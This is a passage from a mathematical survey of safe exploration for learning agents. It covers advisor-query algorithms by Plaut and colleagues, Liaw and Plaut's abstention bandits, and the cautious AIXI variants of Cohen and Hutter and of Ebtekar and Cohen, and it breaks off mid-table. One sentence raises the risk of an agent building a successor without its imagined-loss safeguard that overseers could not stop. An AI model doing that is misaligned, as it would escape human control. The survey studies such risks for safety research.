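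Sharp thresholds look like a problem for this assumption. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, advice about one would be misleading for the other. They answer that the two scans would then not really be similar, and that a better numerical encoding would place them far apart. This makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but someone or something must supply distances that already reflect where small differences matter.

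Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Plaut and colleagues describe an advisor who takes action 1 inside one short, hidden interval between 0 and 1 and action 0 everywhere else, where any departure from the advisor's choice is fatal. Suppose the interval could be in any of 100,000 places, and the agent receives a million random inputs and makes 10,000 queries. The agent has at most a 10% chance of querying inside the interval. On average, ten inputs fall there, so an agent that hasn't found the interval will almost certainly make a fatal mistake.

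### Why similarity alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general, even with local generalization. For any algorithm whose number of queries is sublinear in T, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1. Regret can't exceed 1, so in these worst cases the advisor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

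The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is right. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is lower by L times the distance from the input to the nearer end of the section, so the loss is zero at the ends and reaches its maximum of L/(2f) in the middle. This satisfies local generalization because any input in another section is at least as far away as the nearer end. Since both actions are equally good at every boundary, the right action in one section doesn't reveal the right action in the next, and each query gives the agent information about only one section.

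The proof depends on choosing the right number of sections. If there are no more sections than queries, the agent can ask once in each section and never make a mistake afterwards. If there are as many sections as steps, they are too narrow for mistakes to matter much. Each mistake then loses at most L/(2T), so an agent that is wrong on every step still survives with a probability of at least

(1 − L/(2T))^T ≈ e^(−L/2)

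which is 61% for L = 1. So f must grow faster than the number of queries, to leave most sections unexplored, but more slowly than T, to let the small losses add up without limit. The proof takes f to be about the square root of the number of queries times T.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 10,000 queries in a million steps. There are then 100,000 sections, and the agent can query in at most a tenth of them. In the rest it has to guess, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each mistake lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step by an average of 1/(4f), or 2.5 in a million, so the agent's probability of surviving all million steps is about 32%. With 10¹² steps and 10⁸ queries, there are 10¹⁰ sections, and the probability of survival is only about 4 in a million.

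The advisor's policy in this construction consists of f unrelated facts, but the agent can ask fewer than f questions. An agent can succeed only if the advisor's choices follow a pattern it can learn.

### Measuring how complicated a policy can be

The positive result assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the advisor's policy. The class may be infinite, but it must be learnable in ordinary online learning, where a learner predicts the right action for each input in a sequence and no mistake has lasting effects. Learning theorists have two measures of this learnability, both of which apply to policies with two actions.

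The VC dimension of a policy class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For example, a class might contain every policy that opens a valve when the pressure is above some fixed threshold. For a single pressure reading, some of these policies open the valve and others don't. But for two different readings, no policy opens the valve at the lower one and keeps it closed at the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. The policies in the impossibility proof can combine actions freely across all f sections, so their VC dimension is f and grows without limit.

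The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The opponent picks each input and reveals the right action after the learner predicts it, but some policy in the class must fit all the revealed actions. The best learner keeps every policy that fits the actions revealed so far and predicts the action that would leave the set of policies with the larger dimension. Each mistake then lowers the set's dimension by at least one. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adapts this argument to learners that also receive feedback on intermediate steps.

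The valve policies have an infinite Littlestone dimension. The opponent can always pick a pressure between the highest reading so far at which the valve should stay closed and the lowest so far at which it should open, then declare the learner's prediction wrong. Some threshold still fits all the answers, so the opponent can do this forever.

This strategy requires the opponent to choose inputs from ever smaller intervals. Inputs are σ-smooth if, on every step, no region has a probability greater than 1/σ times its share of the space. With σ = 0.1, a region that takes up 1% of the space can have a probability of at most 10%. The environment may still react to what the agent does, but it can't concentrate the inputs on a single point. The theorem covers classes with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are smooth, and classes with a finite Littlestone dimension for any inputs.

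### Hedge with a check for unfamiliar inputs

The algorithm combines a standard learner, Hedge, with a rule for asking about unfamiliar inputs. Hedge gives a weight to each policy on a finite list and follows a policy drawn at random in proportion to the weights. If the class is infinite, the agent uses a finite list of policies that approximates it closely. A parameter ε controls both how often the agent queries and how similar two inputs must be. On each step, the agent does the following:

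1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), it queries the advisor whatever the input is, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy and looks up the action that the policy proposes.
3. It then finds the nearest input on record for which the advisor chose that same action. If this input is more than ε^(1/n) away, the agent queries the advisor and adds the new input and the answer to its record. If not, it takes the proposed action.

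Suppose the advisor opens a valve at pressures above 0.63 and the distance limit is 0.0001. The agent has recorded the advisor opening the valve at 0.63002 and 0.80 and leaving it closed at 0.40. At a pressure of 0.50, Hedge wrongly proposes opening the valve. The nearest recorded "open" is about 0.13 away, so the agent asks the advisor and learns that the valve should stay closed. At 0.62995, Hedge makes the same mistake, but the nearest "open" is 0.00007 away, so the agent opens the valve without asking. Local generalization limits the added risk from this error to 0.00007 · L.

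The check considers only recorded inputs for which the advisor's action matches the proposed one, because a nearby input with a different action does not support the proposal. If the agent had asked at 0.62995 and learned that the valve should stay closed, that record would not support opening it at 0.6299. García and Fernández's earlier algorithm also asked for help when the nearest stored situation was too far away. Here the distance limit shrinks as the horizon grows, which makes a proof possible.

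### Few mistakes, each with a small cost

A mistake is a step on which the agent acts alone and chooses differently from the advisor. The familiarity check lets the agent take an action alone only if the advisor has chosen that action at an input no more than ε^(1/n) away, so each mistake lowers the payoff by at most L · ε^(1/n).

To bound the number of mistakes, Plaut and colleagues use a result by Matteo Russo and colleagues about a version of Hedge that sees the right answers only on random queries. With N policies on its list, this version makes on average at most 2 · ln N / p² more mistakes than the best policy on the list, or 2εT · ln N with the chosen p.

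The agent's regret is at most the number of mistakes times the largest cost of one. This holds for the product as well as for the sum of the payoffs, because lowering some factors between 0 and 1 never lowers their product by more than it lowers their sum. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is therefore at most of order

εT · ε^(1/n) = T · ε^(1 + 1/n)

Hedge without the check would make few mistakes, but any one of them could be fatal. An agent that used only the check and copied the nearest advice could lose up to L · ε^(1/n) on every step. To keep the total loss small over T steps, it would need a distance limit well below 1/T, so almost every input would count as unfamiliar.

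The number of queries also stays sublinear. The agent makes √(T/ε) random queries on average. Few queries about unfamiliar inputs follow a wrong proposal from Hedge, because wrong proposals are rare. If the proposal was right, the new input is more than ε^(1/n) away from every recorded input with the same action. If the largest distance between any two inputs is D, only on the order of Dⁿ/ε inputs per action can be that far apart. Doubling D in ten dimensions therefore multiplies this part of the bound by 1,024.

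### What the rates mean for a million steps

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)). Up to constants and logarithms, the regret is then of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, with constants and logarithms left out, this gives:

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance at which an input counts as familiar | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
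| Number of mistakes | 100 | 1.9 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Share of steps with a query | 10% | 72% |

With ten dimensions, the agent asks for help on most steps and still has a regret of about one half. The regret bound doesn't fall to 0.1 until the horizon is 10²¹ steps, and the agent would still ask for help on 32% of them. This is because the number of points needed to cover a space at a given spacing rises exponentially with its dimension. Describing a patient or a street would take many more than ten numbers.

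The omitted factors make these figures worse. For a class with a Littlestone dimension of 1 and L = 1, the proof gives an extra factor of 2(1 + ln T), or about 30. The regret bound is then about 0.3 for n = 1. For n = 10 it is about 15, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. For smooth inputs, the bound also grows in proportion to 1/σ.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give a more general proof that works with any good learner in place of Hedge. One such learner makes at most d mistakes when it sees every answer, where d is the Littlestone dimension. If it queries for only a random 10% of the answers and learns only from those, the queries reveal about one in ten of its mistakes. Since they can reveal at most d mistakes in total, the learner makes at most 10d mistakes on average.

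The new regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). At a million steps, the agent queries on about 3.2% of steps for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. The regret exponent is slightly worse than before, but for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, the steps of the proof combine to give a regret of at most L · d · T^(−1/(2n+2)), with no logarithm or hidden constant. With L and d both equal to 1, this is 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.53 for n = 10, instead of 0.3 and 15. (These figures are for the difference of products or sums. The bound on the logarithmic regret also divides by the smallest possible payoff, so it requires that no action is ever certain to be fatal.)

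### When mistakes are frequent but harmless

With the valve policies, an opponent who can choose each input exactly can force a standard learner to make endless mistakes. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can still avoid catastrophe in this case. The opponent's inputs get closer and closer to the threshold, where local generalization makes both actions almost equally safe, so the frequent mistakes do very little harm.

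Their algorithm for this case takes a single number as input and assumes the advisor's policy switches between actions only a few times. The agent divides the range into buckets of length 1/g, queries once in each bucket it enters, and repeats the advisor's answer for later inputs there. If the advisor's choice changes within a bucket, that answer is wrong for part of the bucket, and the agent could repeat the error up to T times. So once the agent has used a bucket for T/g steps, it splits the bucket in half, which halves the largest possible loss from a mistake. It keeps the earlier answer for the half that contains the queried input and queries again only when an input falls in the other half.

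If the advisor's policy has at most K segments, each with a constant action, the regret is at most 2LKT/g². For inputs between 0 and 1, the agent makes at most 5g queries. The valve policy has two segments, so with L = 1, a million steps and g = T^(3/4), or about 31,600, the regret is at most 0.004 and the agent queries on at most 16% of steps. The bounds have no hidden constants, and the agent doesn't need to know L or K. Plaut and colleagues prove these results only for one-dimensional inputs.

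### What the agent must know

The agent needs the class of policies, the horizon T, the dimension n and a reliable way to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags unfamiliar inputs, could supply the distances. The agent doesn't need hypotheses about the environment or knowledge of L or how smooth the inputs are.

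The requirement that the class contain the advisor's policy is a form of realizability that concerns only the advisor's choices, not the whole environment. Kosoy's ε-sane advisor may choose at random among actions that are free of traps. The advisor here may have dangerous habits, but it must always choose the same action for the same input. A tired surgeon who makes the wrong choice on one step in a thousand, for no reason visible in the input, doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee even if the surgeon's slips are harmless.

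If there are more than two actions, the agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each one to predict whether the advisor would take it. The agent acts alone only if no copy would query and at least one predicts "yes". Using one copy per action multiplies both the regret bound and the query bound by the number of actions.

The need to know T in advance is harder to remove than Plaut and colleagues suggest when they say that standard doubling tricks are enough. As with Kosoy's algorithm, a restart can't undo the risks taken in earlier, shorter runs. With n = 1 and a first run of 1,000 steps, the rate gives a regret of 0.1 for that run. Each later run adds less, but the total approaches 0.48 instead of zero. A longer first run lowers this total, but not to zero. Plaut and colleagues also say that choosing the settings as a function of T is the key to subconstant regret.

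### Running time and open problems

The algorithm with Hedge is too slow for most uses, because its running time is at least T times the number of policies on its list. For arbitrary inputs and a class of Littlestone dimension d, the proof uses a list of up to (eT/d)^d policies. When T is one million, this limit is about 2.7 million policies for d = 1 and about 5 × 10²⁸ for d = 5. The agent also needs time to construct the list.

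Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a faster algorithm exists. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) studies a related question for ordinary online learning, where the learner can call a subroutine that answers questions about the class, and fewer calls lead to higher regret. For a million steps and a VC dimension of 5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner can achieve a regret of about 32,000 with 10²¹ calls or about 250,000 with 10¹² calls. An agent that must avoid catastrophe can't easily make this trade. Even if each mistake added only a 0.0001 risk of catastrophe, 32,000 mistakes would be far too many.

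Another open question is whether a finite VC dimension is enough when the inputs are completely arbitrary. The valve policies show that it is enough for some classes, but no one has proved that it is enough for every class. Plaut and colleagues would also like an alternative to local generalization. They avoided Bayesian methods because of the computing time, but think it is too early to give up on them.

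The model also assumes an advisor is available on every step. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without one might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has had serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. This model can't represent such learning because the agent gets feedback only from queries. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explores another way to do without an advisor, by letting an agent in a bandit problem abstain when the risk is too high.

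## Earning high reward without resets in infinite state spaces

In the catastrophe model of Plaut and colleagues, payoffs measure only the chance of avoiding disaster on each step, so a delivery robot would probably score well by never leaving its depot, even though it would deliver nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, published by Plaut and colleagues in final form in 2026, sets a harder task. The agent gets a single run of T steps in an MDP, with no resets, and some of its actions may be irreversible. It must earn nearly as much reward as its advisor would have earned, while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

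The MDP may have infinitely many states, each described by a list of n numbers. Regret compares the agent with its advisor, who starts from the same state but follows a separate path. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of queries can both be sublinear, and believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states and irreversible actions. They cite an earlier algorithm by Maillard and colleagues (2019), which gets help in the form of trial runs from the agent's current state. That algorithm covers only finitely many states, and its regret bound is linear in the worst case.

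### Four problems and the steps between them

A reduction turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. Plaut and colleagues use three reductions to turn a solution to a well-understood prediction problem into one for the MDP.

| Problem | What the agent must do | When it sees the advisor's action | Required regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | Predict the advisor's action | On every step | Sublinear |
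| Active learning | Predict the advisor's action | Only when it queries | Sublinear |
| Avoiding catastrophe | Survive nearly as often as the advisor | Only when it queries | Subconstant |
| MDP | Earn nearly as much as the advisor | Only when it queries | Sublinear |

In every problem except the MDP, regret compares the agent and the advisor on the same sequence of states. In the MDP, the advisor follows its own path. Each reduction works with any algorithm that has a good enough guarantee for the previous problem, so a better prediction algorithm would also improve the final result.

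### Learning from a sample of the answers

The agent can adapt a full-feedback prediction algorithm to active learning by querying at random. On each of the T steps, it queries with probability k/T, so it makes k queries on average, and it shows the algorithm only the steps on which it queried. If the algorithm makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps with full feedback, the agent makes at most (T/k) · R(k) mistakes on average over all T steps.

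This works because the agent decides at random whether to query, regardless of the state or the prediction. The queried steps are therefore a fair sample of all the steps. They form a shorter full-feedback problem, so the algorithm's original guarantee applies to them. Plaut and colleagues also show that the states on the queried steps are as smooth as those in the full sequence.

The rest of the proof works only if the learner makes very few mistakes. A typical online learner has a regret of about √k, which becomes T/√k over the whole run, and this is more than √T because k is smaller than T. A check for unfamiliar states can reduce the harm from each mistake, but its distance limit must stay above about T^(−1/n) to keep the number of queries sublinear. The bound on total harm would then be at least of order T^(1/2 − 1/n), which doesn't vanish when the dimension n is two or more.

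The proof therefore relies on the agent knowing a class of policies that contains the advisor's. With full feedback, the agent can learn with at most d mistakes if the class has Littlestone dimension d, and with on the order of d · log k + 1/σ mistakes if the class has VC dimension d and the states are σ-smooth.

### Limiting the harm from each mistake

The second reduction adds the catastrophe algorithm's check for unfamiliar states, with a distance limit of ε. As before, total regret is then at most Lε times the number of mistakes.

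The check could undermine the prediction algorithm's guarantee, because it overrides some proposals and adds answers that are not a random sample. The agent prevents this by keeping two records. The first holds the answers it received in unfamiliar states, and only the check uses this record. The prediction algorithm learns only from the second, which holds all its proposals, including those the agent didn't carry out, but only the answers to the random queries. The algorithm therefore learns as if there were no check, and the bound on its mistakes still holds.

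### Why general safety brings reward

The algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also works for the MDP without any changes. Avoiding crashes alone would not be enough, since the parked robot does that and earns nothing. But the agent never sees the payoffs, so the same behaviour must achieve low regret for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, not just those that penalize crashes.

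Plaut and colleagues can therefore decide afterwards what to call a catastrophe. If the advisor would drive out onto the road, they can define staying in the depot as the catastrophe. The parked robot is then certain to cause a catastrophe that the advisor is certain to avoid, so the robot's regret is 1. An algorithm that parks can't have subconstant regret for every possible payoff function, even though parking may be safe in a particular MDP.

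The proof uses this freedom on every step. Let Δ_t be the largest difference between the advisor's and the agent's probabilities of being in any given set of states on step t. Both start from the same state, so Δ₁ is zero. The difference can grow only when the agent acts differently from how the advisor would act in the same state, and then by at most as much as that action changes the probabilities of the next state.

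To add up these effects, Plaut and colleagues choose a set of states for each step and count any move outside it as a catastrophe. The agent's total regret for these payoffs is the sum of its actions' effects on the probabilities of the chosen sets. The catastrophe guarantee bounds this sum by an R(T) that goes to zero as T grows, whichever sets they choose, so Δ_t is at most R(T) on every step.

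### Worse states and worse actions

Let s_t be the agent's state on step t, a_t its action, u_t the state the advisor would have reached alone, and π the advisor's policy. Plaut and colleagues split regret by adding and subtracting the reward that the advisor's actions would earn in the agent's states:

state-based regret = E[Σ r(u_t, π(u_t)) − Σ r(s_t, π(s_t))]

action-based regret = E[Σ r(s_t, π(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)]

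State-based regret measures how much reward the agent loses by reaching worse states than the advisor, while action-based regret measures how much it loses by choosing actions with lower immediate rewards in the states it does reach. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, suppose the advisor goes to Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, and the agent goes to Hell, where the reward is 0. The agent's state-based regret is T − 1, but its action-based regret is zero because the advisor couldn't get any reward in Hell either.

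Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a difference of Δ_t in the probabilities can lower the expected reward on step t by at most Δ_t. The state-based regret is therefore at most T · R(T), which is sublinear because R(T) goes to zero. The catastrophe guarantee has to be subconstant because, if R(T) stayed constant, the agent might have a fixed chance of spending almost the whole run in a worse part of the environment.

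The action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, since each mistake loses at most one unit of immediate reward. Therefore only the transitions have to satisfy local generalization, and two neighbouring states may have very different rewards.

For example, suppose there are a million steps, states are one-dimensional, and L and the Littlestone dimension d both equal 1. The agent makes at most about 32 mistakes on average, and each changes the next state's probabilities by at most 0.001, so Δ_t never exceeds about 0.032. The state-based regret is at most about 32,000, or 3.2% of the maximum reward, while the action-based regret is at most 32. Almost all of the bound comes from the risk that an early mistake affects everything after it.

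### Theorem 10 and its assumptions

Theorem 10 combines the three reductions. The agent must know T and a class of policies that contains the advisor's. The basic version covers two actions. The transitions must satisfy, for all states s and s′,

‖P(s, π(s)) − P(s, π(s′))‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of next states. In addition, either the policy class has Littlestone dimension d, or it has VC dimension d and the distribution of every next state is σ-smooth. Up to constant factors, Plaut and colleagues then prove

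regret ≤ L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ)

queries ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

where D is the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. The 1/σ terms disappear in the Littlestone version.

Both exponents approach 1 as the number of dimensions grows. With L = d = 1 and constants and logarithms left out, the regret bound gives:

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Average regret per step after a million steps | Steps needed for an average of 0.1 |
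|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

These exponents come from having to cover an n-dimensional space, as in the catastrophe bounds, rather than from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko proved a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state MDPs in which the agent can recover from every mistake. A set of recorded demonstrations could reduce the number of queries, because the agent would no longer have to cover the space through queries alone.

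The factor E[Dⁿ] weakens the claim that the result covers unbounded environments. The state space may be infinite, but the number of queries stays sublinear only if the region the agent visits grows slowly enough. A space probe that moves one unit further into new territory on every step has low regret, but it asks for help on every step because it never returns to a familiar state.

The condition on transitions is also stricter than it looks, because total variation ignores how close the resulting states are. Suppose steering slightly left takes a car to one exact position, and steering slightly right takes it to another a millimetre away. The two outcomes never coincide, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Any state where the advisor steers left must then be at least 1/L away from any state where the advisor steers right. The condition is easier to satisfy if random disturbances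 make the outcomes overlap.

Smoothness requires some randomness of this kind, but it also limits which traps the theorem can cover. An agent in a trap stays there with probability 1, which σ-smoothness allows only if the trap fills at least a fraction σ of the space. With σ = 0.1, the VC version of the theorem doesn't apply to any environment with a trap that fills less than 10% of the space. The Littlestone version doesn't have this limit, but it excludes even simple threshold policies.

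Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. In the smooth case, it follows a weighted mixture of policies from a finite list that approximates the whole class. The list may need up to (41T)^d policies. For a million steps, that is 41 million if d is 1 and about 10³⁸ if d is 5. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly.

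### No worse than the advisor, and no better

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will outperform its advisor, and the proof implies that it can't do so by much. The agent and the advisor have nearly the same probability of being in any set of states, and the agent rarely acts differently from the advisor, so the agent's reward can't be much higher or lower than the advisor's. If the advisor earns 0.6 per step where the best policy would earn 0.9, the agent's average also approaches 0.6. If the advisor regularly enters traps, the agent will enter them about as often.

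The agent cannot improve on the advisor because it never uses the rewards, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn from them which safe actions are best. The algorithm in effect imitates the advisor. Its achievement is learning to do this in a single run without making a fatal error.

### Choosing between action and inaction

Providing an advisor for every deployed system could be impractical. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut study an agent without one. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. On each step, it receives a random input and either commits to following that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

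Two assumptions give the agent some of the information it would otherwise get from an advisor. The first is that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The second is that this reward is positive at the origin. The origin represents the most familiar input, and inputs farther from it are less familiar. Regret compares the agent with a policy that makes the better choice for every input.

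Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action at least once. Suppose the reward for committing to input x is 1 − L‖x‖, and the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite. An agent that always commits on the first step then has infinite expected regret. In the Cauchy distribution, for example, half of the inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, but very distant ones are common enough to make the average infinite. The proof also covers agents that commit with a fixed positive probability or wait a fixed number of steps before committing.

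Their other impossibility theorem shows that caution is not always enough. Suppose every input lies at a distance of T. The policy may work everywhere, so that committing always earns 1, or its reward at that distance may be only 1 − LT. The agent can find out which is true only by committing. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing even once loses 999 in the bad case, while never committing loses 1,000 in the good case. Whatever the agent does, its expected regret averaged over the two cases is at least 499.5, so regret grows linearly with T in at least one case. Unlike the agent in the two-world example, this agent knows of a safe action, but taking it gives no information about the other action.

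### Exploring only where mistakes are affordable

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only inside a trusted region, a ball of radius ln T around the origin, and always abstains outside it. A single commitment inside the region can lose at most about L · ln T, which is about 14 for L = 1 and T = 1,000,000 steps.

The agent divides the region into small cells with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps an average of the rewards it has received in each. It keeps committing in a cell until it has high confidence that committing loses reward everywhere in that cell, and then abstains there. The agent can therefore commit in untested cells inside the region, because no single mistake there loses much reward.

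Leaving out constants and the factors for L and the noise, the expected regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

The first term is the regret from learning inside the region, and the second is the reward lost by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the probability in the second term goes to zero, so regret is sublinear, but the probability may fall slowly. With Cauchy inputs, about 4.6% fall outside the region when T is a million steps, and 2.3% when T is a trillion. The first term is also large at first. In one dimension, it exceeds T until T reaches about 25 million steps, whereas an agent that always abstains never has regret above T.

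Liaw and Plaut ran small simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 steps. They drew the inputs from either a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, or a Cauchy distribution. The reward for committing on input x was either always 1 or 1 − |x|. They compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard bandit algorithm that explores without regard to risk.

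The standard algorithm failed badly only when the inputs were Cauchy and the reward was 1 − |x|. It did well in the other three combinations, where distant inputs were either too rare or too harmless to matter. The cautious algorithm did well in all four, though it gave up some reward where caution was unnecessary. For example, with Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 everywhere, about 4.8% of inputs fall outside the trusted region at 500,000 steps, and the agent loses the full reward on each. Always abstaining also loses reward, about 0.28 per step on average with Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 − |x|.

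These simulations are designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and Liaw and Plaut offer them as illustrations, not as a rigorous test. The algorithm needs to know L, T and the noise level. It also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a car in fast traffic or a surgeon halfway through an operation may not have.

The inputs don't depend on what the agent has done, so the model has no traps. A loss of 1,000 cancels all the reward the agent could earn in 1,000 steps, but only 0.1% of what it could earn in a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is catastrophic at every horizon, and suggest that later work could instead use MDPs with inescapable trap states.

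## How the guarantees compare

Kosoy's theorem and the results of Plaut and colleagues cover agents that see the full state of their environment. They also require either a finite list of hypotheses or a way to measure how similar two states are. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) assumes none of this. Its agent has one or more advisors and may see only part of the environment, and what happens next may depend on the whole history. The main requirement is that some computer program could generate the environment.

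### A large loss that never comes

The agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program can generate. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves its prior probability. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but Ebtekar and Cohen let some of the agent's hypotheses include a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue, so it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

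Suppose nobody has ever pulled a certain red lever. One hypothesis agrees with the true one about everything until someone pulls the lever, and then predicts a reward of −L on every step forever. The two hypotheses fit the past equally well, so the evidence can't distinguish them. If the false one has probability 0.001 and L is 2,000, the expected value after pulling the lever is at most 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 2,000, or −1.001. The agent delegates whenever the value of its best option is −1 or less and otherwise takes that option, so it doesn't pull the lever itself.

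An agent this cautious might never find out that its advisor knows a better strategy, so it also delegates at random, with probability t^(−1/3) on step t. The advisor stays in control for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps each time, because a strategy may take time to produce reward. These random delegations become rare only slowly. With γ = 0.99, the advisor controls about 70% of steps around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

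The delegations for safety don't keep growing with time. Their expected number is at most

(L / (1 − γ)) · ln(1/w)

where w is the prior probability of the true environment. With γ = 0.99, L = 2,000 and a true environment whose program is 100 bits long, this is about 14 million steps, however long the agent runs.

### Regret along the agent's own history

At each step, Ebtekar and Cohen compare the value of the agent's policy with that of the best advisor, both continuing from the agent's history so far. They exclude advisors that the agent almost never consults. They prove that, for any small number ε, the number of steps among the first T on which the agent falls short by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε).

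The bound of order T^(2/3 + ε) is described as a regret bound, but it limits the number of bad steps, not the sum of losses. The other bound, of order T^(2/3) · ln T, is on the sum of the squared shortfalls, where a shortfall of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the plain sum of the shortfalls is then at most of order T^(5/6) · √(ln T), which is still sublinear but grows faster than the bound on the squared sum.

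Entering a trap adds little to this kind of regret, because both policies continue from the agent's own history. In the two-world example, an agent that enters the trap on its first move has a total shortfall of only about 1 after a million steps.

The choice of measure also explains how a finite bound is possible here. Cohen and Hutter (2020) wrote in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that traps rule out regret bounds in environments this general. The newer bound doesn't contradict them, because they meant regret against a policy that follows its own path.

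### Protection from simple events

The protection from traps comes from a separate result. Let E be an event that a program can recognise from the history of actions and observations, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. There is a constant C, the same for every event, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent never causes E by its own choice until an advisor has caused it. The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it. It only has to have a short enough description.

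In the two-world example, "someone has taken action b" is about as simple as an event can be. If L is large enough, the agent starts by delegating. In the a-safe world, the advisor takes a, and the agent is never the first to take b. As in Kosoy's setting, the advisor has to avoid the fatal action but doesn't have to recognise it as fatal.

With a larger L, the advisor must also cause an event more times before the agent may cause it. If L is a thousand times the minimum for an event, the advisor must cause the first 36 occurrences. Kosoy's agent has no such margin, so a single harmless slip by the advisor can be enough to make it trust a fatal action.

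This protection slows learning. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L needed to rule it out. The bound on squared shortfalls grows with L², and its average over T steps falls only as T^(−1/3), so doubling L means running the agent 64 times as long for the same guarantee. The agent also can't tell good new events from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent may be unable to achieve a result simply because it requires more skill than any advisor has.

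Another danger is that the agent might create a successor without the large imagined loss, and an advisor who took over could be powerless to stop that successor. The safety result covers this only if building such a successor has a short enough description and no advisor has already done it.

### Two earlier results with outside help

Golden Handcuffs develops an idea from Cohen and Hutter, but their agent is made cautious in a different way. Their agent takes its most probable hypotheses until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case over those hypotheses. It delegates when, under a randomly drawn hypothesis, the advisor would earn clearly more than this worst case. With probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as its advisor and the chance of delegating goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no rates for either.

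Their safety result also covers simple events. For such an event E, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most (1 − β)/(c · w). Here w is again the prior probability of the true environment, and c is the relative weight of a hypothesis that agrees with the true environment until E happens and then gives no reward. If c is 2^(−20) and w is 2^(−100), keeping this probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be below about 10^(−38). Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could raise w by watching its advisor for a long time before acting. The newer result avoids the problem of small w because the L it requires depends only on the event, not on how complicated the environment is.

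*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) relies on trial runs instead of an advisor's choices. Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier regret bounds on reward that use outside help and allow traps, the one in *Active Roll-outs* and Kosoy's. They say that both grow linearly with the number of states, but the bound in Kosoy's 2019 theorem contains the number of hypotheses instead. The number of states can affect that bound only indirectly, for example through the loss from temporary mistakes.

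### The results side by side

In the table, n is the number of dimensions of a state or input. The rates omit constants, and those from Plaut and colleagues also omit logarithms. Any event listed under the demands on the advisor is the catastrophe that the agent should avoid.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe | Plaut and colleagues, reward | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
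| Environments | MDPs with finitely many states | Any sequence of inputs, with local generalization | MDPs with infinitely many states, with local generalization | Any on a countable list, with hidden states allowed | Any that a program can generate, with hidden states allowed |
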